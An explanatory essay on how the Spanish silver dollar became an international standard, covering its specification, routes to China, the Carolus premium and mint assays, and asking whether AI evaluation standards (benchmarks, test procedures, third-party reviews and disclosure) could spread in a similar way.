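# How the Spanish Dollar Became a World Standard, and Whether AI Evaluation Standards Could Spread the Same Way

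## The coin, the tests and the question

The Spanish dollar was a silver coin worth eight reales. The real was the ordinary silver coin of Castile. The Spanish Crown fixed the dollar's weight and purity in 1497, and mints in Spain, and especially in Spanish America, struck it until the mainland empire fell apart in the early nineteenth century. Spaniards called it the peso, and English speakers called it the piece of eight or the dollar. Merchants from Philadelphia to Canton accepted it as payment and quoted prices in it, and many of them lived where Spanish law did not apply.

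An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. Developers, governments and independent groups all run evaluations, but they do not all use the same tests, and two scores on the same test may come from different methods. The Spanish dollar became a common standard among people whom no single authority could force to use it. Could AI tests become common to developers and governments in the same way?

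### Eight reales of silver

The specification starts from the Castilian mark, a weight of about 230.05 grams. Under the 1497 rules a mint cut 67 reales from each mark, so a dollar weighed

230.05 g ÷ 67 × 8 = 27.47 g.

Part of that was alloy. Fineness, the share of a coin's weight that is pure silver, stood at 930.5 parts in a thousand, which gives

27.47 g × 0.9305 = 25.56 g of silver.

*Itinerarios mundiales de una moneda supra-nacional* (García Guerra, 2006) describes the same coin in the units of the time, as 8.375 pieces to the mark with a fineness of 11 dineros and 4 granos. Pure silver was 12 dineros of 24 granos each, so the coin was 268 parts silver in 288, which is the same fineness. *Global Silver* (Irigoin, 2018) gives a slightly higher silver content, 25.61 grams, which does not fit 67 reales to the mark.

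García Guerra finds that weight, fineness and face value all held from 1497 to 1686, apart from a short-lived alteration in 1642. In the American mints the old specification lasted longer still, until about 1730. Irigoin's figures for the cuts that followed, with the loss worked out against the 1497 coin, are these:

| In force from | Reales per mark | Weight | Fineness (thousandths) | Silver | Loss since 1497 |
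|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1497 | 67 | 27.47 g | 930.5 | 25.56 g | – |
| about 1730 | 68 | 27.06 g | 916.7 | 24.81 g | 2.9% |
| 1772 | 68 | 27.06 g | 902.7 | 24.43 g | 4.4% |
| 1786 | 68 | 27.06 g | 895.8 | 24.25 g | 5.1% |

So the legal silver content fell by about 5 per cent in just under three centuries. Published percentages vary because historians choose different dates. The fall is a little over 4 per cent if measured only to 1772, and a little over 2 per cent between the coins of 1730 and 1786. All these losses are small for the period. By Irigoin's figures, the Dutch gulden lost 11 per cent of its silver between the early seventeenth century and 1681.

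The cuts of 1772 and 1786 changed the coin's alloy but not its size or total weight, so a merchant could not detect them even with good scales. That took an assay, a test of how much pure silver a bar or coin contains.

### Money by weight and money by count

Bullion is metal that people value by weight and fineness. Specie is metal in the form of coin, which they usually just count. A jeweller buying a broken gold chain as bullion will weigh and test it before naming a price, while a baker paid in specie only counts the coins. Robert Morris, then in charge of American finances, gave the usual account of why coins exist in *Robert Morris to President of Congress*, a letter of January 1782. Weighing was inconvenient and assaying was difficult, so states stamped the metal in order that its "weight and fineness might be known at the first View".

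A coin that saves its users this trouble can be worth more than the silver in it. The difference is called the coin premium, and the dollar had one by the early 1700s. Irigoin quotes Charles Lockyer, a trading-company agent who wrote in 1711 that dollars in Asia were worth more as coin than melted down.

Irigoin calls the Spanish dollar a de facto international standard. A de facto standard is a specification that most people use because others use it or because it serves them, not because a law requires it. For example, the QWERTY layout became standard on English-language keyboards without a legal mandate. A network effect occurs when something becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app has this effect because it is useless to someone if nobody else has installed it.

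A standard can benefit from a network effect without owing all its success to it. The Spanish dollar would have kept some value even for the only person who accepted it, because it could be melted down for its silver. AI tests have no such material value, so how far the dollar's history applies to them depends a good deal on how much of its success came from the silver and how much from the number of people using it.

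Revolutionary America shows why such a standard was useful. Americans kept accounts in pounds, shillings and pence, but the value of a shilling varied from state to state. By Morris's account, a dollar was worth five shillings in Georgia, six in Virginia, eight in New York and thirty-two and a half in South Carolina. A New Hampshire farmer who heard the price of wheat near Charleston had to make enquiries and do sums to understand it. Morris thought the dollar was about the only coin in circulation that could pass for a general standard.

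### An issuer with no power over foreigners

The dollar had a central issuer, the Spanish Crown, which set the coin's weight and fineness, licensed the mints and taxed the silver. But before the 1730s the Crown mostly did not run the American mints itself. According to Irigoin, it sold the posts of treasurer, assayer and engraver to rich individuals or religious corporations, and the buyers leased them to wealthy locals, who might subcontract the work. Royal management reached Mexico City in 1732, Lima in the 1750s and Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, only in 1771, after the coin's most notorious minting fraud had taken place there.

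The Crown also had a financial reason to keep the coin sound. Debasement, or lowering a coin's silver content while keeping its face value, would have raised money quickly. García Guerra argues that the Crown did better by charging modestly for silver coinage and protecting trust in the dollar, which brought millions of pesos' worth of silver to the mints and earned the Crown a little on each peso. It showed no such restraint with Castile's small change, because people needed it for daily spending and could not easily replace it, whereas an owner of silver could take it to a mint in another country.

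All of this gave Spain power over the coin, but no Spanish official could force a merchant in Canton or Boston to accept a dollar, or punish one who preferred something else.

People who talk about a "standard" tend not to distinguish three jobs that were separate in the dollar's history: defining the standard, certifying that a given thing meets it and, in some cases, requiring people to use it. The Crown defined the dollar, and the mint's assayer certified each coin, which carried the assayer's initial and the mint's mark. Outside the empire, any requirement to use dollars had to come from a local government.

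Morris's letter shows the jobs divided among different bodies. Congress set its demands for money from the states in dollars, so an American body was requiring the use of a coin that Spanish mints had certified and that Spain could redefine whenever it liked. Morris warned that American rules about money "would be overturned" if the Spanish government put more alloy into its dollars, and nothing guaranteed that it would not. He also used assays, rather than relying on the stamp, to judge the coin's silver content. The best assays available gave about 373 grains of fine silver to the dollar, or 24.17 grams, roughly one per cent under the legal content of 1772. Four years after the letter, Spain lowered the fineness again. Congress had no say in the cut, which removed less than one per cent of the silver, too little to cause a collapse.

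### What an AI evaluation looks like

Many of the scores that developers publish come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Google with 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them (there are four).

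The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers scored 18 models on them in more than one way. On a single try at each question, the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right. When a family counted as passed only if the model succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent on the same questions. Some of the other models fell much further. Both kinds of score are correct, but buyers would form rather different ideas of how far to rely on a model depending on which one they saw.

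Tests for dangerous capabilities are usually less tidy. Developers worry, for example, that a model capable of AI research might speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set an early-warning threshold for this capability and published a report on the risk in August 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the company's reasoning in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

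Two competent parties looked at the same models and reached different conclusions, which is hard to imagine with the mugs. Part of the reason is the kind of evidence involved. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same risk and objected to the weight the company put on a survey about the use of its models. METR found problems with the survey's sample size and with the wording and coarseness of its questions. It concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

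Those reviews are already third-party work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not build, and how much it can learn depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

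Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers got METR's main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but not enough to redo the work.

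### A test, a procedure or a form of report

"A standard for AI evaluation" could mean that every developer's model takes the same test. It could also mean a common procedure for running tests, whatever questions they contain, or a common form of report that lists what an evaluator has to disclose.

The procedure includes the number of tries, the scoring rule and the test setup, or harness, which consists of the software, tools, instructions and computing budget with which a model takes the test. It also includes elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the best a model can do. An evaluator who makes too little effort may report that a model cannot do something it could have done with a better prompt or one more tool.

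Work on common procedures has begun. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), announces guidance from a network of public institutes. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks to suit a purpose, keeping settings and scoring comparable, elicitation and record-keeping, but it does not prescribe a single test for everyone. On reporting, AISI points to a separate paper by the Canadian institute, which argues that evaluators should state their aims and methods openly but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon, mount a cyberattack or defeat a model's safeguards.

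The coin had rough counterparts to all of these. The dollar itself was the common object. The assay was a procedure that worked on any silver, whether Spanish, Dutch or Japanese. The marks on the coin were a very short report, identifying the mint and the assayer responsible. A trader could rely on assays without ever handling a dollar, so assaying did not have to spread with the coin.

The AI versions could also be adopted separately, and probably would be, because they require different concessions. A common test is easy to understand and compare, but wide use exposes its questions. If they turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score may reflect memory. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions to the public. A common procedure avoids this weakness because an evaluator can publish the rules for running a test and keep the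 questions secret. Two governments that would never show each other their questions on biological weapons could still agree on how many tries a model gets. A common form of report requires even less agreement about method, but it requires disclosure, which conflicts with the developer's commercial interest, as in the case of Anthropic's redactions.

### Adoption or mandate

The argument for voluntary adoption is that a good test, procedure or report format saves its users trouble, as a coin saved them an assay, and becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Developers would then want results that customers and foreign governments already recognise, without being forced to seek them. The argument for a mandate (a legal duty to use a standard or undergo a test, with penalties for refusal) is that developers have different motives from merchants. A merchant who took a bad dollar lost money,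 so he had every reason to check. A developer whose model does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities has a reason to choose another test or publish nothing, and the people who would be harmed may have no part in the transaction.

A sceptic can reply that both sides are in too much of a hurry, because the tests are not yet good enough and standardising them would spread their faults. Even tests in subjects with right answers can be flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in every one, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. These flaws made the best models look substantially weaker than they were.

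Irigoin writes about money and METR about AI models. Neither compares coins with AI tests, so the comparison is only as good as the similarity between them. That similarity matters most on three questions: whether an outsider can check a test result as an assayer could check a coin, whether a test still measures what it was meant to once developers try to score well on it, and whether governments that distrust each other would accept the same test.

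## Why the Spanish dollar spread: silver, familiarity or power

The Spanish dollar could hardly have become common abroad if Spanish America had produced less silver. Irigoin puts the total mined in the Spanish and Portuguese possessions up to the 1800s at about 86,000 tons, or roughly 350 tons a year for 250 years. Japan, which had earlier supplied much of China's silver, may have produced 150 to 200 tons a year in the early seventeenth century, but only about 60 by the 1640s. The American total covers only metal that officials recorded when they assayed, taxed or coined it, so the real figure was higher.

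Most of this silver left America already coined, and between 85 and 95 per cent of the American coinage was eight-real dollars. In the late eighteenth century the mints struck about 28 million dollars a year. From 1772 the coins carried a portrait of the king, first Charles III and then Charles IV. English speakers called them Carolus dollars, after the Latin form of the name, and Chinese users called them "Buddha heads". The American mints struck over a billion portrait dollars between 1772 and 1818, containing more than 24,000 tons of silver, although production of true Carolus dollars ended soon after Charles IV lost his throne in 1808.

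### The routes to Asia

The Atlantic route ran from Veracruz in Mexico and Portobelo in Panama to Seville, and after 1700 to Cadiz. For most of the period a convoy of about a dozen ships made the crossing each year. More than 80 per cent of the silver on board belonged to private merchants, who owed much of it to French, Genoese and English suppliers, so the dollars soon left Spain. Smugglers took more silver, and well-informed people at the end of the eighteenth century thought that 17 to 20 per cent of all the precious metal ever mined had escaped taxation.

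The East India companies, which held national monopolies on trade with Asia, carried dollars from northern Europe round the Cape of Good Hope. The Dutch company shipped the most silver until the 1720s, the French in the 1740s, and the English after the Seven Years' War. Silver made up 90 to 93 per cent of the value of European cargoes to China, where European manufactures sold badly.

The Manila galleon also carried silver across the Pacific, from Acapulco in Mexico to the Spanish colony at Manila, where Chinese merchants sold silk and porcelain for it. Irigoin estimates that this route carried 50 to 75 tons of silver a year, most of which went on to China, but the Crown had little control over the trade and the records are poor.

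American ships joined the trade after independence and within a generation had taken over the supply of silver to China. *A Trojan Horse in Daoguang China?* (Irigoin, 2013) puts the American share of China's silver imports at 4 per cent in the 1780s, 64 per cent in the late 1790s and nearly all in 1819 and 1820, when imports at Canton peaked at about eight million dollars a year. The Americans got the coins by trading with Spain's colonies.

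In India, mints run by Indian rulers, and later by the English East India Company, melted down most foreign silver to make rupees. China had no mint for silver coins, so a Spanish dollar that reached Canton could stay in circulation for decades.

### Three explanations

Frank King, a historian of Chinese money whom Irigoin quotes, thought Chinese users had sound reasons for preferring the Spanish dollar: it was reliable, it was familiar, and customs and tax officials accepted it. These reasons roughly match three explanations of why the dollar spread, and historians weigh them very differently.

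One explanation is that merchants wanted known amounts of silver, and Spain happened to supply them in the most convenient form. Without dollars, a Chinese merchant made large payments in sycee, silver ingots that private firms cast in many sizes and degrees of purity. He measured their weight in taels, but the tael differed from town to town and from one kind of business to another. H. B. Morse, a customs official who also wrote the history of the English company, counted over 170 recognised varieties. Each payment in sycee therefore needed scales and often an expert. A dollar contained close to the same weight of silver year after year, and anyone who doubted it could melt one to check. Users also marked down bad dollars, such as those from the Potosí fraud and the uneven ones that appeared after 1808.

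The second is familiarity. Its classic statement, *On the Origins of Money* (1892) by the Austrian economist Carl Menger, predates modern talk of network effects. Menger asked why anyone would give up useful goods for little metal discs. He objected to the answer many writers had given since Plato, that law or general agreement had made the discs money. He argued that such an important decision, made in so many places, would have left some trace in the historical record, and he could find none.

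Menger's own answer starts from differences in what he called saleableness, or how easily a good can be sold. A man with corn or cotton can sell at any time at close to the market price, while a man with astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may wait for months or take a heavy loss. Someone with goods that are hard to sell therefore does well to exchange them for something easier to sell, even if he has no use for it, because he can then more readily buy what he wants. A few people notice this first. Others see them prosper and copy them, and each new user makes the favoured good even easier to pass on. Traders thus converge on a money "without convention, without legal compulsion", largely through habit.

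Menger's account fits the dollar well, but he was explaining why people settled on silver and gold, and he deliberately set aside the stamp on the coin. For China, we need to explain why people preferred one stamp to another on pieces of silver that were otherwise much the same. His reasoning extends easily to that case, since a known stamp also makes silver easier to sell, but his argument does not include this step.

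Supporters of the third explanation, power, point to Spain's strength and to the Chinese state's failure to provide its own silver coins. Spain held the richest mines in the world. At Potosí the Crown assigned indigenous labourers to mine owners under a compulsory draft, and it sold miners mercury and gunpowder below the market price. (In Mexico, Irigoin points out, most mine workers were free and earned wages.) No other state could have issued coins on that scale. The Chinese government collected important taxes in silver but issued no silver money. The editor of the *Chinese Repository*, an English-language journal, wrote in 1863 that the government was too weak to punish counterfeiters everywhere and not honest enough to keep a coin uniform for years. On this account, merchants' tastes need not have mattered much.

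These accounts lead to different expectations. If the dollar spread because of its silver, a new coin with as much silver should have done about as well. If it spread because it was familiar, such a coin should have struggled, and people should have preferred whichever coins they were used to. If it spread because of Spanish power, its advantage should have shrunk when Spain lost its empire.

### Rival coins

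In 1601 the mint of Elizabeth I struck the portcullis crown for the East India Company as a substitute for the Spanish dollar, with the same weight and fineness, but it failed. A Prussian company trading from Emden, on the North Sea, issued a silver thaler for the same purpose in the 1750s, and that failed too. Irigoin connects these failures with what Chinese buyers recognised. Charles Lockyer, the trading-company agent, advised in 1711 that when dollars were expensive, the most profitable silver to take to China was old English plate. Chinese dealers knew the marks that English goldsmiths put on it, so they did not object to English silver as such. But the evidence on the two coins is thin, and they may have failed because they arrived in much smaller quantities than their rivals.

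The early United States dollar is a better-documented case, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Financial History* (2023), the first of these coins reached Canton in 1796, where dealers discounted them and melted them into sycee. The magazine attributes this to their silver content, which was 371.25 grains against 377.25 in the Spanish coin, a shortfall of 1.6 per cent. However, the higher figure matches the Spanish specification of 1772. Spain had been striking a lighter coin since 1786, and the American dollar fell short of that one by only about 0.8 per cent. A difference that small might justify a small discount, but it hardly explains why dealers would not use the coins at all. *Financial History* also notes that the American coins were unfamiliar and made the shroffs, the moneychangers who tested silver, suspicious. Scarcity was again a disadvantage, as the United States had struck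 only about 1.2 million silver dollars by 1806, when President Jefferson stopped production.

A coin could also contain too much silver. *China Inside Out* (Irigoin, Kobayashi and Chilosi, 2023) describes the "trade dollars" that foreign governments made for the Chinese market in the later nineteenth century. France struck 13 million from 1885, with slightly more silver than the Mexican dollars then in use, and people hoarded them or melted them down. When two coins pass at the same rate, a careful person spends the one with less silver. By the paper's figures, however, the French coin's advantage was only about 0.2 per cent, which seems a very small reward for the trouble of melting it, so there may have been other reasons.

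A commercial guide of 1863, which Irigoin quotes, warned that the Chinese valued dollars differently even when their weight and purity were the same. Undamaged Spanish coins with Charles III's head had sometimes earned a premium of 12 per cent at Canton. Those with Ferdinand VII's head stood only a little above par, and one kind of older Spanish dollar, stamped with a letter G, could be 5 per cent below. But the dollars of the new Latin American republics had passed more easily than Spanish ones in Ningbo and on the nearby island of Chusan during the war of 1842.

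This pattern seems to reflect local experience with particular coins, since neither silver nor Spanish power accounts for it. Coins with Ferdinand's head came from the same empire as those with Charles's, and the republican coins came from governments that had thrown Spain out.

### The Carolus premium

In October 1856 a correspondent of the *New York Times*, writing from an American steamer at Shanghai, reported that 100 Spanish Carolus dollars would buy 150 American or other silver dollars. Mexican dollars of equal weight traded at the same discount. The American government lost money on every Carolus it bought to pay its officers, because navy paymasters counted the coin as one dollar like any other. The correspondent could find no reason for the difference except "the prejudice of the Chinese". Spain had lost its mainland American colonies about thirty years earlier.

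Other evidence supports this high figure. Irigoin and her co-authors found the Mexican coin at a 34 per cent discount to the Carolus in Shanghai that year, equivalent to a Carolus premium of about 52 per cent. Lu Quansun, the governor of Fujian, had described the problem to the throne in 1855. He wrote that assayers got 6.5 mace of pure silver from a dollar (a mace is a tenth of a tael), yet in his native region of Jiangnan, around the lower Yangzi, its price had risen from about seven mace to eight and then nine. He found this hard to explain, but thought part of the reason was that every country village had people who understood this money, while sycee had to be taken to a shroff.

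To learn how unusual China was, Irigoin and colleagues collected about 15,000 prices of coins, bullion and bills from newspapers in London, India and China between 1828 and 1870, and converted the silver prices to a common measure of pure silver. In London, silver cost almost the same in dollars as in bars, except for a few years in the early 1860s, after very large shipments to China may have left Mexican dollars scarce. In Calcutta, the gap between forms of silver never exceeded 9 per cent, and sycee tended to be slightly more expensive than dollars. They found wide, lasting differences only in the Chinese ports.

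The reported premiums do not all measure the same thing, but the direction up to 1856 is clear enough:

| Date | Place | Carolus dollar compared with | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | Canton | sycee, allowing for purity | 8.7% | Irigoin |
| 1829 | Canton | sycee | 6–8% | Irigoin |
| 1830s | Canton | sycee | 14–15% | Irigoin |
| 1855 | Jiangnan | silver found by assay | 38% | worked out from Lu's figures |
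| September 1856 | Canton and Hong Kong | high-quality sycee | 27% | Irigoin and colleagues |
| October 1856 | Shanghai | Mexican dollars | 50% | *New York Times* |
| December 1876 | Shanghai | silver content | 14% | *North China Daily News* |

These prices show roughly how much of the coin's value lay in its silver. By Lu's figures, silver made up 72 per cent of the price. In Shanghai, it made up about two-thirds in 1856, if a Mexican dollar then sold for roughly the value of its silver, and 88 per cent twenty years later. The rest, between about an eighth and a third, came from people's willingness to accept that particular coin. AI tests can gain the same kind of acceptance, but they have nothing equivalent to the silver. With the dollar, acceptance came second, growing while the silver limited what people could lose by taking the coin.

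### Why equal silver did not mean equal value

The premium on a familiar coin can arise without any prejudice in its favour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two coins each contain silver worth 100 pence. Everyone knows coin A and accepts it without testing it. Nobody knows coin B, so each person who receives it pays a moneychanger 2 pence to test it. Both coins will change hands five times, and the fifth person to receive them will melt them.

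The fifth person pays 2 pence to test coin B and gets 100 pence of silver, so he offers 98. The fourth also pays 2 pence and expects to sell the coin for 98, so he offers 96. By the same reasoning, the first person offers 90 pence for coin B, while coin A is worth 100 to everyone. A plain lump of silver needs the same testing as coin B, so it also sells for 90. Coin A therefore has a premium of 11 per cent over uncoined silver without anyone acting foolishly.

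The premium depends on what people expect others to accept. If the second person starts to suspect that the third will demand a test, coin A loses value at once, although its metal is unchanged. In November 1856, American merchants in Shanghai wrote that the Chinese had grown used to the Spanish dollar's fineness, uniformity and inscriptions and would do business in no other coin, which was hampering the trade of more than 50 million people in the interior. They too called this a prejudice, and it may have been one by then, since the Mexican dollar had become a decent coin. But a tea grower who recognised this would still have gained nothing by accepting Mexican dollars if his neighbours refused them.

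If coin A is worth 100 and a lump of the same silver costs 90, people should be turning lumps into coins, which the example doesn't account for.

### Asymmetric arbitrage

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear, which normally brings the two prices together. Where a mint is open to the public, arbitrage keeps the price of a coin close to the value of its silver. When coins are dear, people take silver to the mint, pay a fee and bring away coins. When coins are cheap, people melt them. If *p* is the price of the coin, *s* the value of its silver, *m* the cost of melting it and *f* the mint's fee, then

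*s* − *m* ≤ *p* ≤ *s* + *f*.

In China, a coin's value had a lower limit but no upper limit of the same kind. Irigoin calls the result an asymmetric adjustment. People could melt a coin that fell below the value of its silver, as they did the early American dollars. But nobody could take sycee to a Chinese mint and get Carolus dollars for it, whatever fee he offered.

For a time, merchants could also limit the premium by bringing in coins from abroad. Bell & Co., a British firm, bought Carolus dollars outside China at the same price as other coins of equal purity and sold them in Canton for 14 to 15 per cent more. It could then buy Mexican and South American dollars there at 6 to 7 per cent below par and profit again. Irigoin and colleagues calculate that in the 1830s and 1840s it was profitable to ship Spanish dollars from Britain to China, but not other kinds of silver. This trade would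 have eliminated the premium if the coins had still been minted. Because they weren't, every coin that a dealer melted or a farmer buried reduced the supply. By 1856 a Shanghai newspaper was complaining that Carolus dollars could no longer be found in Europe at any price.

Forgery could have restored the upper limit on the premium, since a competent silversmith could make his own Carolus dollars from good silver and keep the difference between the coin's price and the value of its metal. Irigoin mentions several Chinese attempts to imitate the coin, in Fujian, Taiwan and elsewhere, and says that none lasted long. *Foreign Silver Coins in the Market Culture of Nineteenth Century China* (2007), by the historian Richard von Glahn, gives imitations a much larger role, counting them alongside the real coins as the main means of exchange in the markets of South China. If he is right, the premium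 survived a good deal of copying. Perhaps enough users could tell a copy from an original, or the copies were too poor or too few to meet the demand. Either way, the missing mint explains how a premium could last, but not why people wanted this coin in particular.

Von Glahn describes how two Chinese regions came to treat the dollar differently. In Jiangnan the Carolus dollar became what he calls a fiduciary standard, meaning that its value rested on trust and no longer just on its metal. Guangdong, the province around Canton, went back to treating coins as pieces of silver, and people there used broken coins and "chopped" ones, stamped by dealers who had handled them. Lu's memorial of 1855 describes the same divide. In Fujian and Guangdong a badly defaced dollar was worth as much as sycee, while in the provinces around Shanghai people refused chopped dollars and wanted clean ones. The silver,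 the issuer and the lack of a Chinese mint were the same in both regions, which leaves local habit and local trade to explain the difference.

In much of China people also kept accounts in dollars, even when no coins changed hands. Irigoin draws on the historian Mio Kishimoto, who found that wage agreements, land contracts and house rents used a standard equal to the value of the Spanish coin from the mid-eighteenth century. One of Kishimoto's sources welcomed no longer needing weights and scissors to handle silver. Someone who owed rent in dollars had a reason to want dollars, or at least to keep counting in them, and this must have made the habit harder to break.

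### Prices after 1866

The *North China Daily News*, a British newspaper in Shanghai, printed coin prices that allow a closer look at the later period. Its columns and those of a few other papers give monthly figures from June 1866 to December 1924, although the Carolus quotations have gaps and stop in 1899. In December 1876, 100 Carolus dollars cost 83 Shanghai taels and contained 72.7 taels of pure silver:

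83 ÷ 72.7 = 1.14, a premium of 14 per cent.

The following May, 100 Mexican dollars with practically the same silver content cost 76.25 taels, a premium of about 5 per cent. The Mexican coin had by then been current in China for more than twenty years, but its premium was still well below that of the Spanish dollar, which no mint had made for two generations.

Regressions on these premiums give mixed results, but they suggest that the coin was worth more when people had more use for it. The Mexican premium rose with the London price of silver. It also rose by about one percentage point a month in the last three months of 1911, during the revolution that ended the Qing dynasty, which is consistent with people wanting a coin they trusted in troubled times. It fell when silk crops failed in 1879, 1883 and 1885 and merchants had less silk to buy. In annual figures, the premium is correlated with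 exports, including tea and silk, but not with imports, including opium.

Other results fit less well. Trouble in the banking system should have driven people towards coin, but different measures of it gave conflicting results. The Carolus premium moved in the opposite direction from the Mexican one when the silk crops failed. The Carolus data cover far fewer months and begin ten years after its premium peaked, so they are little help in explaining how the premium arose.

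Coins also sold at times for less than the silver in them, which the lower limit should have prevented. This was probably because the Shanghai tael was partly a banking unit. Merchants could pay each other in taels by cheque or draft, and they would pay a little extra for taels when this was more convenient than carrying coin. Melting coins also took time and money, so small gaps between their price and their silver value could persist.

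### Who paid for the standard

Economists often describe standards as public goods. *Between public and private* (Bunduchi, Williams and Graham, 2004) applies this view to the standards that formal standards bodies produce, citing Charles Kindleberger's *Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods* (1983). Everyone can benefit from such a standard, nobody can shut others out, and nobody can collect the full value it provides to its users. This raises the usual worry about public goods, that too little may get made if the producer cannot charge the users.

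In the years before 1728, the Spanish Crown took as tax one of the 67 reales coined from each mark of silver, and the mint kept three more for its work. Once a coin was minted, the Crown earned nothing more from it, however many times it changed hands. When Bell & Co. made 14 per cent on a Carolus dollar in Canton, the Crown received none of the gain. The mints still had a reason to produce coins because a coin is an ordinary private good, meaning that if one merchant has it, another does not.

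The distinction became important once Spain no longer supplied the coins. Anyone could still copy the specification, and several governments copied it closely. But coins that people already trusted ran short, and a published weight and fineness could not replace them.

### Governments that adopted the coin

Several governments with their own mints recognised the Spanish dollar in law, generally after people were already using it. In 1704 Queen Anne issued a proclamation valuing it at six shillings throughout England's American colonies, where it was the most common coin. This uniform rate did not last, as the range of values in Morris's letter of 1782 shows.

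The new United States went further by basing its own currency on the Spanish dollar. The Continental Congress issued its paper money in Spanish dollars, and the Mint Act of 1792 created an American dollar worth one Spanish dollar, though it contained slightly less silver. The Spanish coin remained legal tender, which creditors had to accept in payment of debts, until Congress ended the arrangement in 1857 (Irigoin gives 1856). Even with a national mint, Spanish coins made up 80 per cent of the coin in circulation in the United States before 1830, by an estimate that Irigoin cites.

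In 1797, during the war with France, the Bank of England was short of silver and issued Spanish dollars as a stopgap. It stamped a small head of George III on the coins and issued them at four shillings and ninepence, threepence above the mint's valuation. Hong Kong, a British colony from the 1840s, took the Spanish dollar as its standard instead of sterling. Its mint opened in 1866, struck two million dollars and closed two years later.

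Official support was not always enough to get a coin accepted. In 1830 the ruler of Cochinchina, in what is now southern Vietnam, tried to issue a silver coin of the Spanish weight, but about a third of it was copper. His successor improved the alloy but lacked the silver to make enough coins, and they fell out of use. In China, an imperial edict of 1825 set a rate between Spanish and republican dollars for customs payments. Ten years later, foreign merchants in Canton were still asking, without success, for the two to be accepted at equal value.

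The change to the Mexican dollar took organised effort, most of it private. According to accounts that Irigoin cites, merchants brought in about 12 million Mexican dollars at once in 1853, and the new coin replaced the old one fairly quickly in Canton. The change was harder in Shanghai because inland silk producers insisted on the Carolus. In June 1856 Chinese banks there began issuing bills in taels on their own initiative, and within a year the foreign merchants had also moved their accounts from dollars to taels. Mexican dollars then spread as coins for everyday use. According to a report by the British consul, quoted by Irigoin and colleagues, the Carolus had bought 1,800 to 1,900 copper coins in Shanghai for three or four years, but by January 1858 it bought 950 to 1,000, partly because copper coins had become scarce.

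Even then, some people away from the ports preferred the old coin. In 1901, a Carolus dollar was still worth 20 to 23 per cent more than the silver in it in the countryside around Wuhu, a trading town on the Yangzi.

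## How the coin was checked, and the two times the standard failed

Anyone who took a Spanish dollar without testing it relied on tests others had already done. Officials tested the silver before it became coin, and moneychangers tested the coin afterwards, sometimes many times. These checks were never as reliable as the dollar's reputation suggested. They failed badly at Potosí in the seventeenth century, and again across Spanish America after 1808.

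### Inside the mint

Silver reached the mint in bars. An assayer tested each bar, and officials stamped it with the royal mark, which certified its fineness and showed that the owner had paid the tax on it. In the most accurate test, the fire assay, the assayer weighed a small piece of the bar and melted it with lead in a porous cup. The lead and any copper in the piece oxidised and soaked into the cup, leaving a bead of nearly pure silver. If the piece weighed 1,000 milligrams and the bead 930, the bar was 930 parts silver in a thousand.

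Workers then melted the bars, corrected the alloy, cast the metal into strips, cut out blanks and hammered a design onto each one. The finished coin carried the initials of the mint and the assayer, which made bad coins traceable but could not prevent them. Irigoin notes that users could easily identify coins from a mint with a bad reputation.

Besides a salary, the buyers of the mint's senior posts earned a fee for every mark of silver they assayed and coined. Sending a doubtful batch back to the furnace therefore cost them time and money. Knodell and Vizcarra (2022), in *Resource Endowments, Agency Problems, and Monetary Outcomes in Two Colonial American Mints*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the Crown) depends on another (the mint's officers) whose work it cannot see. Anyone with scales could detect a light coin. But the naked eye could not tell silver of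 93 per cent purity from silver of 80 per cent, and a mint that let its coins slip from one to the other saved

(93 − 80) ÷ 93 = 14 per cent

of the silver in them. The mintmaster's lawful share of the coinage was about 1 per cent.

So a great deal depended on the assayer. At Potosí his post sold at auction for 85,000 pesos in 1632. *Corrupción y Dominación Colonial* (Lane, 2015), a study based on the mint's archives, found that the post's owner, Juan de Figueroa, lived in Lima and never visited Potosí. Figueroa leased the post out, and in the 1640s the work was done by a silversmith, Felipe Ramírez de Arellano, who had to pay the rent before he earned anything. The post of engraver belonged to a Jesuit college in northern Spain.

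### Edges, scales and chopmarks

Early dollars from Spanish America were rough lumps called cobs, which workers cut from the metal with shears. No two had quite the same outline, so an owner could clip a little silver from the rim, spend the coin at face value and sell the clippings. Mints later brought in rolling mills, which made strips of even thickness, and screw presses, which struck round coins with a patterned edge. Mexico got these machines in the 1730s, but Potosí only in the 1770s. Clipping one of the new coins left a visible gap in the pattern, but the machines did nothing to stop a mint from using bad alloy.

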